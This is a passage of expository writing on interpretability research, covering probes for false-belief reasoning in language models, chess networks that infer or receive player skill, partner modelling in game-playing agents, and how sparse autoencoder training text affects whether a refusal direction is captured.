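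The "think vector" in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) is named after the verb "thinks", not after written reasoning. The researchers gave 17 models 192 versions of the false-belief task, some ending with a phrase such as "John thinks the wine is in the" and others with "John goes to get the wine from the". They compared the probabilities of the two possible locations, so no model wrote out any reasoning, including those trained for it.

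In OLMo 2 13B, the verb "thinks" raised accuracy from 54% to 94% when the character's belief was false, but lowered it from 90% to 19% when the belief was true. The verb seems to push the model away from the real location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from ordinary usage, since people often say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false.

The vector is the difference between OLMo 2 7B Instruct's activations on the versions with "thinks" and its activations on the versions without it. Adding the vector to the activations on versions without the verb improved the model's answers about false beliefs but harmed its answers about true ones. The vector was always tested on a story that hadn't been used to compute it, so it couldn't have contained the answer.

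This matters for written reasoning because models often write phrases such as "Ann thinks" when they reason about beliefs. If a model's answers improve after such a phrase, it may have worked out what Ann believes, or the verb may just have made it less likely to answer with the real location. Stories in which the belief is true would separate the two explanations, because avoiding the real location would then produce wrong answers.

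Studies of reasoning models on belief tasks have mostly measured their answers, with mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning is associated with more failures and that limiting its length improves performance. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust, based on established psychological tests and newly written variants. Neither result shows when a belief becomes readable in the activations.

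### Known beforehand or newly derived

Suppose a probe detects what Ann thinks Ben believes only after the model has written that Ben was out. The model may have had the answer before the probe detected it, or it may have derived the answer from the written steps. In the second case, the model would at first have had only what Audi calls a disposition to believe, and the written reasoning would have formed the belief.

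Like the activations, the chain of thought can't contain more information about the answer than the story does, but it can make that information much more explicit. This raises the floor, because once the model has written "Ann thinks he believes they are in the drawer", a program that only searches for words can find the answer. Researchers therefore need to measure the floor again at every point where they probe, and the most useful readings come before the model writes the conclusion.

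A correct early reading doesn't prove that the model had already worked out the answer. Xu and colleagues found that, on almost every task, their early readings were correct less often than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without a chain. They interpret these readings as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a complete but unwritten line of reasoning.

The effect of changing a model's reasoning chain depends on the type of change. Cox and colleagues replaced whole chains with "...". This changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could mostly reach the same answers without the text. When the researchers instead used chains containing a misleading mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, a task on which most models gained little or nothing from reasoning. A model can therefore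 follow a written step even when it could have answered correctly without it.

Nadgir and colleagues' equations are a clearer case of derivation. Their model solved 97.3% of them when it wrote out the current equation after every step, but only 56.4% when it answered directly. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, the model tended to continue from that equation rather than from its own earlier work.

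In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed a single activation vector at the end of a prompt that asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer directly. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, higher than the 69% the model achieved with a full chain of thought. They built a separate vector for each question from activations in that question's own chain, and used the correct answer to decide which activations to favour. When they instead used the average of a task's vectors, accuracy stayed at 46%. The experiment therefore shows that a single vector can carry the information the model needs to reach an answer, but not that the model had that information before writing the chain.

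Conclusions that need written steps differ from the context-gated knowledge in the example of the annoyed customer. A network that is counting words could have inferred the customer's mood in the same pass if the task had called for it. But asking for parity isn't enough, because the models need to write the count as they go. If a probe finds nothing before the written reasoning starts, the network may not have computed the answer yet, but it may still be able to reach it by writing.

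No one seems to have settled which of these descriptions fits nested beliefs, but a replay experiment could. Researchers would record reasoning chains for many stories like the one about Ann and Ben, varying the locations and who saw each move. They would then cut each chain after every sentence, probe for Ann's view of Ben's belief, and make the model answer immediately. If both methods succeeded before the chain began, the model would have computed the answer beforehand. If both stayed at their baselines until the chain included the fact that Ben was out, then succeeded before the drawer appeared in it, the model would probably have computed the answer from what it had written. If the immediate answers were right from the start but the probe failed, the probe would be at fault.

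## Chess models and the strength of the players

A chess player's strength, like some properties of a chain of thought, can be inferred only after enough text has accumulated. The first move rarely distinguishes a beginner from a master, but 30 moves usually give some evidence of the player's strength. This information can help a network predict people's moves, because strong and weak players often choose differently in the same position.

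Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. On the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 500 points gives about 0.95, so the stronger player should win nearly every game.

### Reading strength from a record of moves

For *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Their only task was to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", using a vocabulary of 32 characters. They were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Even so, the larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes could identify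 what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights.

Karvonen then looked for the players' strength in the model's activations. A probe that predicted White's exact rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of classifying White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. With activations from turns 25 to 35, the probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained one.

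The untrained network provides a rough baseline, since its activations still carry clues from the characters in the record. On Garg's measure, the trained model's probe closes (0.905 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) = 69% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. A classifier that counted openings, captures and checks might set a higher baseline than random weights do. In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen also acknowledges that the probe may have found a feature that usually accompanies skill, rather than skill itself.

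Probes predicted the player's skill best from the last layer and the board position best from layer 12. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the position and some candidate moves in parallel with an estimate of the player's strength, and that this estimate affects the final choice between moves. If so, the chess model uses the player's strength at nearly every move without a special prompt, much as the Othello network uses the board.

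This is also an example of the accidental human modelling that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about. Chess moves can reveal more than strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reliably identified individual players from just a few of their games.

### Why early moves reveal little

Karvonen skipped the first 24 turns because skill would be hard to predict early in a game. To see why, imagine an ideal observer who starts with some odds that White is strong and updates them after each of White's moves:

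new odds = old odds × P(move | strong) / P(move | weak)

Both probabilities are conditional on the game so far. If strong and weak players are equally likely to open with e4, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from the move. If White later makes a mistake that 10% of weak players and 2% of strong ones would make in that position, the odds that White is strong fall to a fifth of what they were. Small hints also add up, since ten moves that are each 1.2 times as likely from a strong player multiply the odds by about six.

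Opening moves are poor evidence because many people know them by heart. Monroe and colleagues' main test set for predicting human moves leaves out the first ten moves of every game because a model can easily memorize them.

Even a whole game leaves a lot of doubt about a player's rating. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a network on Lichess games solely to estimate ratings. Its average error was 239 points when it used only the moves and 182 when it also had the players' remaining time. Always guessing the average rating gave an error of 346. In one sample game, White put a knight where Black could simply take it, and this lowered the network's estimate of White's rating by only 14 points, from 1255 to 1241.

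The first three moves of a game give little evidence of a player's strength, so even the best probe can't be very accurate at that point. A probe that finds nothing there is therefore not evidence of context gating. The same limit applied to the real chatbot users who had revealed little about themselves.

### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen tested the models in positions that sensible players would rarely reach. A program made the first 20 moves at random, and the model then played against the weakest level of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The model's win rate, with draws counted as half, fell from 69.6% to 16.7%.

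Karvonen also steered the model with a skill vector, the average activations in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the vector should push the model towards stronger play, and subtracting it towards weaker play. Each win rate comes from 5,000 games:

| Model and start | No steering | Towards strong | Towards weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
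| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops in the last column are weak evidence that the vector represents skill, because many kinds of interference would make a model play worse, though Karvonen checked that at least 98% of its moves stayed legal. Interference is much less likely to cause the rise from 16.7% to 43.2%. The vector has no information about the position on the board, so the model must already have been able to find the better moves.

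Karvonen suggests that the model plays badly after 20 senseless moves because it infers that the players are weak. It learned to continue games the way their players would, and people who play like that are unlikely to start playing well on the next move. If Karvonen is right, the model's bad moves are accurate predictions, and someone who tested it only in such games would greatly underestimate how well it can play.

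Karvonen tested this by running the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings. The probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill, as the explanation predicts, but it was trained on ordinary games and can output only "weak" or "strong". It could label all bizarre games "weak" for reasons unrelated to the players, much as the age probes drifted towards "child" in the last rounds of uninformative small talk. And since nearly every game got the same label, the result can't show whether the model plays worse when its estimate of the players is lower.

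The steering results add some support. The vector raised the larger model's win rate by 26.5 percentage points after random openings but by only 2.7 from the normal start, as one would expect if the model already predicted the moves of reasonably skilled players there. Karvonen offers another explanation for the small gain. The players in the training data had an average rating of 1690, which is above the model's own level, so the model may already play ordinary games about as well as it can.

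That limit may not be very firm. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of Karvonen's model on the games of individual grandmasters, and every copy became stronger than the original. But the extra training could have taught the copies more about chess, which adding a fixed vector could not do.

### Weak players or unfamiliar positions

Steering recovered only half of the larger model's lost performance. In a second blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the model has more ability that a better intervention could bring out or struggles with games so unlike its training data.

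The true recovery may be more than half, because some random openings leave one side almost lost before the real game starts. If these openings favour each side equally often, even a model at full strength would score below its usual 69.6% from them, closer to 50%, so the comparison overstates how much there was to recover.

The idea that unfamiliar positions do some of the damage is plausible, however, because they can weaken a model that has no reason to think about players at all. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million weights to pick Stockfish's best move from a description of the board. The model never saw the moves that had led to the position, and its target was always the best move, however badly the people in the game had been playing. The researchers then tested it on kinds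 of position that they had removed from its training data:

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |

In the first three rows, the model chooses Stockfish's top move far less often when the positions are unfamiliar. Part of that drop doesn't reflect worse play, because many moves are about equally good at the start of a game. In the shuffled starting positions, 88.8% of the model's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. The puzzles are a fairer comparison because they generally have a single good solution, and the model lost less than three percentage points on them. Unfamiliarity alone can make a chess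 model play worse, but perhaps not enough to explain a fall from 69.6% to 16.7%.

A better test would keep the position the same and change only the moves that led to it. This is possible because Karvonen's model reads a record of the game, not a board. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, for example, the players could continue 3.Ng1 Nb8 4.Nf3 Nc6. Each side moves a knight back to its starting square and out again, which restores the position. Strong players seldom waste moves like this so early in a game.

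Researchers could insert various kinds of pointless detours into thousands of real games, then run the skill probe and use Stockfish to grade the model's next move. If Karvonen is right, the probe's reading should fall after a detour and the next move should get worse, although the best move hasn't changed. Steering the skill reading back to its earlier level should then restore the quality of the moves. They would also have to check that probes can still read the board equally well, because a strange game record might worsen the moves by making the model represent the board less accurately.

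The reverse test would start with 20 random moves and then let a strong program play both sides for the next 20 turns. A model that estimates the players' strength should gradually raise its estimate and play better, and its moves should improve most in the games where the probe's reading recovers most.

### Goals and abilities of other agents

Game-playing networks can also learn about partners whose behaviour affects their success. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three software agents to spread out over three landmarks on a flat map. The agents received more reward when each landmark had an agent close to it, and lost reward when they collided. Each agent's network took 14 numbers as input: the agent's position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The network had two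 hidden layers and chose a direction in which to accelerate. The agents had no memory, and every episode lasted 25 steps.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict where each of the other agents would end up. At first the probes did extremely well because the agents had settled on favourite landmarks during training. In successful episodes, the third agent went to the third landmark 99% of the time, so a probe could be right almost always by giving the same answer regardless of the activations.

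Another experiment confirmed that these agents weren't adapting to each other. Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two scripted ones that always went to the same places, leaving one landmark free. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the free one was the trained agent's favourite, but in 5% or fewer when it was one of the others. A probe would therefore have decoded the partners' goals almost perfectly from a network whose behaviour depended little on what its partners were doing.

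Shuffling the agents' order before each training episode removed the habit. Probes on the first hidden layer then predicted another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Their accuracy was above chance from the first step and rose during the episode. Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer, which Matiisen and colleagues think is used more for choosing an action. The agent's actions revealed nothing about the others' goals. A researcher who had probed only near the output would have underestimated what the network computes.

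A probe on the first layer also beat a linear probe on the raw input, so the network had made the information more explicit. It is less clear that this information is about intentions. An agent usually heads for a landmark near it, and a linear probe on the input can't compute distance, which is not a weighted sum of coordinates. A fair baseline would have to include a short program that matches each agent to a nearby landmark. This program might do as well as the network, in which case the hidden layer might contain only geometry, such as which landmarks already have someone nearby.

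Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied agents that worked with a partner in Overcooked, a game about preparing and serving soup. Partners differed in how fast they were at each of the two jobs, which an agent can't see at a glance. The agent could decide which job its partner did. Unlike the agents on the map, it had a memory that it updated at every step.

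At the start of an episode, probes for the partner's speed did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the agent saw more of its partner, and one would expect the same of probes for a chess player's rating. But the speed probes improved much less for agents that had trained without any control over their partner's job. Partners' speeds were even harder to decode from those agents' memories than from the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner.

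The early failure and the weak result in agents without control have different causes. At the start of an episode, the agent lacks evidence, and waiting fixes that. An agent that trained without control over its partner had little reason to learn to judge partners, so prompting it differently at test time may not help. Agents that could assign jobs may also have seen their partners try both, which would have given them better evidence. A network can have context-gated knowledge of a property only if the property was useful to it in at least some training situations. If it never was, a weak result may be a true negative.

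### A model that receives the rating

Karvonen's model has to infer how strong its players are. Maia-2, another chess network, receives the players' ratings as input, along with the current board. It is trained to predict the moves that people with those ratings would play, including their mistakes. An experimenter can therefore change only the ratings while keeping the board and the weights fixed.

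Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, used this to ask what happens inside the network when it imitates a weak player. The network might no longer compute, for instance, that its queen is in danger, or it might still compute this but pick a move that doesn't take the danger into account. They call the first a change in how the network encodes knowledge and the second a change in how it uses that knowledge.

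They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating and never switches back. A blunder here is a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Because they selected positions this way, their results show a sharper improvement with rating than Maia-2 shows in an average position.

Jiao and colleagues then trained linear probes for 172 facts about the board. Most of the facts concern threats, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and king safety. A short program can compute each fact from the current position, so the labels are exact. The researchers trained separate probes for each fact at each of 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, using equal numbers of positive and negative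 examples.

The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical fact, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between rating levels. Probes also worked at rating levels they weren't trained on, and those trained at the highest level were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. When Maia-2 blunders like a beginner, probes can still detect from its activations that the queen is in danger.

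Maia-2's design explains some of this stability. The first part of the network processes the board without the rating, so its output is identical for beginners and experts. The rating then affects how two later blocks combine that output. Each block adds its results to what is already there, so facts that the first part has made explicit can easily survive. The probes show that a low rating doesn't erase these facts, but they don't show that the network could still act on them.

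### Recovering the better moves

To test that, Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every move. They retrained this layer to choose the best move, with a separate version for each of the 71 facts that had enough suitable positions. In another experiment they left all the weights alone and amplified internal features associated with the relevant fact. The table shows how often the model then chose the best move in new positions:

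| Rating given to the model | Original | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer almost removed the difference between beginners and experts. Even a layer retrained only on activations from the highest rating chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. It did this without training on low-rating activations, so those must be similar enough to the highest-rating ones for the same readout to work on both.

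Some of the improvement may have come from the training itself. Each new output layer was trained only on positions in which the best move dealt with one particular fact, and the test positions were selected in the same way. Suppose the fact is that the opponent has a poorly defended piece on e5. If the best move is usually to capture it, an output layer can improve a lot by favouring moves that end on e5, without using much information from the activations. Jiao and colleagues found that a layer trained for one fact did worse than the original on positions about other facts, in all but the lowest rating band. They take this as evidence of knowledge specific to each fact, but favouring moves to e5 would produce the same pattern.

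Retraining the output layer on activations from the wrong positions could measure the effect of such habits, because the layer could then learn which moves are common but nothing about the actual board. Training a single output layer on all 71 facts at once would also help, since no one habit would suit every position.

Amplifying features is less powerful, but its results are harder to attribute to other causes. It raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The method uses the experimenters' knowledge of which fact matters, but the network still has to find the move. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the intervention seems to have made the network use the information more without making it easier to decode.

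These experiments are good evidence that Maia-2 keeps basic knowledge of the board when it imitates weak players, even if 82.8% overstates how much of its skill is still present in the activations. Similarly, when Gemma role-played a flat-earther, a suitable probe could still distinguish true answers from false ones. In both cases, the context changed how the model used its knowledge, so neither is an example of context gating.

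### What may still depend on the rating

The 172 facts all concern the current board position, and none requires looking several moves ahead. Jiao and colleagues leave planning for later work. This gap matters because planning is what one would most expect a network to do less of when it imitates a beginner.

Results from Maia-3, a newer model in the same series, suggest that the rating does change the computation. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. Adding up these changes within each layer gives that layer's weight m, and the average depth of the computation is

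depth = Σ (layer × m) / Σ m

For example, if layer 2 has a weight of 3 and layer 6 a weight of 1, the average depth is (6 + 6) / 4 = 3. If the weight of layer 6 rises to 3, the depth becomes (6 + 18) / 6 = 4, although layer 2 contributes as much as before.

Litman found a similar pattern in Maia-3. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the depth for forks (moves that attack two pieces at once, here the king and queen) increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers in a network with only eight layers. One head in an early layer had a roughly constant effect across ratings. For knight forks, two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential and ended up with about 30% of the total weight. One of them seems to link valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could attack them.

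The depth increased for quiet moves and even blunders, as well as for clever moves. Blunders become less likely as the rating rises, so the increase doesn't just reflect growing confidence in a good move. But Litman's measure can't distinguish encoding from use. At a low rating, the later heads may not detect forks, or they may detect them but have little effect on the score. Probing those heads' outputs at every rating would help distinguish these two cases. If the fork became readable there only at high ratings, that part of the computation would be gated by the rating, even if the fork could be read elsewhere in the network.

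The probes in the Maia experiments tested for facts about the pieces, not for the player's rating, which is the social variable. Probing for the rating would have little point, because it is in the input and a probe could succeed even if the network had inferred nothing about a person. Maia-2 therefore shows that information about a person can change how a network uses other knowledge, but not whether networks compute knowledge of people only in some contexts.

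Karvonen's model could connect the two questions because it has to infer the players' strength. Researchers could take its games with random openings and probe for threats, forks and pins at the points where it is about to blunder. If the probes still worked, and adding the skill vector improved the moves without making the probes more accurate, then the model's low estimate of the players' skill would be changing how it used its knowledge of the board. If the probes worked only after the vector was added, the estimate would be affecting what the model computed about the board.

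## A feature dictionary built on web text that missed refusal

A researcher who probes a chess model for forks or a player's rating first has to think of the property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, which it adds together to approximate a larger network's activations. Researchers hope that the entries match concepts the larger network uses, including ones nobody thought to look for. But the autoencoder learns only from the larger network's activations on the text chosen to train the autoencoder. That text therefore acts as a probing dataset, and the dictionary may have no entry for a concept that the text rarely evokes.

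### How a dictionary gets its entries

The standard version, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets it out, turns activations h into a reconstruction ĥ in two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in f is the strength of one entry, and the matching column of W₂ is that entry's direction. Training minimizes the average, over all tokens, of

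‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active entries, which pushes most of the entries in f to zero. The reasoning is that a large body of text covers many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few. To find out what an entry stands for, people read the passages that activate it most strongly.

Training minimizes the average loss over all tokens, so rare concepts have little effect on it. Suppose a dictionary entry for requests that deserve a refusal would reduce the loss by 10 whenever one came up, which in web text is once in a million tokens. Its average benefit would be 0.00001. An entry for a subtle difference between commas might reduce the loss by only 0.1, but on one token in 20, for an average of 0.005. If the dictionary had room for only one of them, training would keep the comma entry, whose average benefit is 500 times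 larger. In chat logs where such requests came up once in 1,000 tokens, the refusal entry's average benefit would be 0.01, and training would keep it instead.

Common concepts can also take up more than one entry. In a toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), dictionaries with up to 24 entries learned to reconstruct points on a circle, and each entry covered one arc. A dictionary that keeps splitting a common property this way may have fewer entries left for rare ones.

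### Why refusal is a useful test

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat models that developers make by training them further. They trained every dictionary on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other text. A dictionary from the base model also worked well on the chat model for Mistral-7B and a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion weights, but not for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training.

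Because the two sets of activations were so similar, it was unclear why chat models refuse some requests that base models don't. Later in 2024, the same team looked for refusal in the dictionaries.

Refusal is a response to another person's request. A web page about a bombing can lead a network to represent danger, but nobody on the page is asking the network for help. At the end of a chat message, the network has to start either an answer or a refusal. Web text contains people turning each other down, but it seldom requires the network itself to respond to a harmful request.

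Earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues also provides an independent standard for the dictionary. They had linked refusal to a single direction, r, in a chat model's activations. Like the chess model's skill vector, r is a difference between two averages, here of the activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. Computing r requires labels, but it shows that the network distinguishes the two kinds of request. If the dictionary can't express r, it is missing something the network represents.

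### Web text against chat logs

The team trained two dictionaries on the Qwen 1.5 chat model, at layer 13 of 24. One used text from the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile passages in the model's chat format, as if a user had sent them.

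By the usual measure, the share of variation in the activations that a dictionary reproduces, each did better on its own kind of text:

| Text used for testing | Trained on the Pile | Trained on chats |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Chats | 75.4% | 81.2% |

A drop of about five points on chats doesn't look like a serious failure. To test refusal specifically, the researchers ran 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through the model, reconstructed the activations with each dictionary, and computed the direction again from the reconstructions. Call the result r̂. The constant b₂ cancels, which leaves

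r̂ = Σ μᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and μᵢ is how much stronger that entry is, on average, on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They compared r̂ with r in two ways. One was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, calculated as for the truth vectors. The other was

relative error = ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖²

For example, if r = (3, 4) and the dictionary recovers only the first component, r̂ = (3, 0), the cosine similarity is 9/15 = 0.6 and the relative error is 16/25 = 0.64. A perfect reconstruction would have a similarity of 1 and an error of 0.

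The chat dictionary was clearly better on both measures, although it used fewer active entries per token on chats (57 against 75). It also expressed refusal much more compactly. When the researchers refitted the weights on the most important entries, it took more than 32 entries from the Pile dictionary to beat a single one from the chat dictionary. The three entries with the largest μᵢ, positive or negative, were also easier to connect with refusal:

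| Rank | Pile dictionary is active on | Chat dictionary is active on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat-format tokens, often after the assistant's reply | Chat-format tokens after a harmful request |
| 2 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry | The same, often after a sexual request |
| 3 | Chat-format tokens after a harmless request | Chat-format tokens after a harmless request |

These descriptions come from a quick look at the passages that activated each entry most. The Pile entry closest in direction to r was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so the researchers think it stands for harm in general. This fits the account of refusal in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a more recent set of dictionaries. In that account, a model learns the concept of harm from ordinary text, and later training links it to a particular way of responding. The Pile dictionary seems to have captured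 the concept but not its link to the response.

A dictionary trained on just 100 million tokens of users' messages alone also reconstructed r better than the Pile dictionary. The presence of requests apparently mattered, because putting Pile passages in the user's place did not have the same effect.

### Separating the text from the model

Refusal might depend on chat training, in which case a dictionary would need a chat model's activations to learn it. To test this, the team trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen 1.5, one on the Pile and one on chats, and tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction, r. For this task, the text mattered more than the model. The dictionary trained on the base model with chats reconstructed r more faithfully than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile, and its closest single entry was more similar to r.

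The chat logs were an evoking context for the base model too, even though nobody had trained it as an assistant. In chat transcripts, a harmful request makes a refusal more likely to come next, so recognizing such requests helps the model predict the text.

Qwen may be an unusually favourable case, though. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries from Qwen2.5 base models lost very little when applied to chat models and chat text. The paper suggests that Qwen's developers included a lot of conversation in the base models' training data. If the same is true of Qwen 1.5, its base model was already partly a chat model, and the comparison would understate the effect of chat training.

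The team also trained only one dictionary for each combination, and chance affects which entries a dictionary learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two dictionaries for part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Dictionaries of the kind used in the refusal study were more stable than the newer kind, and the gap between one entry and more than 32 is large. Still, a few repeat runs would make the result much more secure.

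### Other models and other subjects

Galichin and colleagues tested the effects of text and model on a larger scale, with six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They used the base models to train dictionaries with 65,536 entries on two billion tokens of web text. Switching from web text to chats raised the share of variation that the dictionaries failed to reproduce by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The change of text again had the larger effect, but neither change worsened the overall score much.

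Refusal was a different matter. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the k entries whose activity rose most on harmful requests and found the best combination of them for reconstructing r:

| Entries used (k) | Cosine similarity, chosen on chat model | Cosine similarity, chosen on base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The relative error of a best fit like this is 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity, so even 64 entries leave 1 − 0.51² = 74% of the direction unexplained, by squared length. This figure may make the dictionary look worse than it is, because Galichin and colleagues considered only entries that were more active on harmful requests and could only add them. In the Qwen study, one of the three most important entries was more active on harmless requests and had to be subtracted.

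Only five of the 64 entries chosen on the chat model were also among the 64 chosen on the base model. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training activates existing features in new situations, which they call feature drift. But the base model received the requests without the chat format, and they took its activations at a line break. Some of the difference could come from the prompt, since a refusal is less likely to follow a bare instruction than one in the chat format.

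Training text matters in other fields too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on medical text reconstructed activations on that text better than general ones, and that their entries matched clinical concepts more closely. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well after relatively little training but needs more data to learn the same entries reliably from one run to the next.

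### Missing or split across many entries

The Pile dictionary might have contained refusal, split across many entries. Suppose r is the sum of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length and the dictionary has one entry for each. Each of these entries would have a cosine similarity of only √(1/100) = 0.10 with r, so the dictionary could easily seem to have missed refusal even though the 100 entries together would reconstruct r perfectly.

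The Qwen study can partly test this idea, because r̂ includes every active entry, however small its contribution. r̂ was less accurate for the Pile dictionary than for the chat dictionary, which splitting alone would not explain, so the Pile dictionary had lost part of the direction. The part it kept was spread across many entries, since more than 32 of them were needed to do better than one entry from the chat dictionary. Both explanations seem partly right.

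Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar mixture when they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained, and these counted as harmless. Others disguised a harmful request, with some kinds of disguise kept for the final test. An ordinary linear probe scored at least 0.999 on that test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used a single dictionary entry did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 entries could fit the training examples but did less well on the new disguises.

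The dictionaries came from the chat model, but they were trained on web text formatted as user messages, with no chat replies. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the original dictionaries' full reconstructions, its score on the new disguises was 0.048 lower than with the real activations. So most of the information had survived, spread over many entries. The loss still matters, because the probe now ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, up from 0.1% at most.

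Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it. The same could be true of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied cases where Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer because it didn't know something. In a general-text dictionary, these refusals corresponded to several entries for styles of speech, including polite phrasing, apology and the word "as", which began stock phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The "as" entry was active before every refusal but also before 49% of wrong answers. The dictionary reproduced only half of the variation in these activations, and Kazei warns that the model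 may still carry a signal for which the dictionary has no entry.

Researchers can miss a useful entry even when the dictionary contains it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used reading-comprehension questions to search Gemma 2 dictionaries for entries that detect whether a question is answerable. The best entries reached about 80% accuracy on those questions but transferred unevenly to other kinds. At one layer, the dictionary did contain good entries for equations, celebrities and yes/no questions, but the search had picked out different ones. The training text thus determines which entries a dictionary learns, and the search prompts determine which of them a researcher notices. Better search prompts can find overlooked entries, but even the most harmful request won't activate an entry for refusal if the dictionary didn't learn one from its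 training text.

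## How the cases differ and how to tell them apart

The web-text dictionary missed refusal because of the text it was trained on, not because of what the network computed. Other failed readings have other causes, which are easy to confuse because they all produce a low score. The cases also differ in what changed between the input that evoked less and the one that evoked more:

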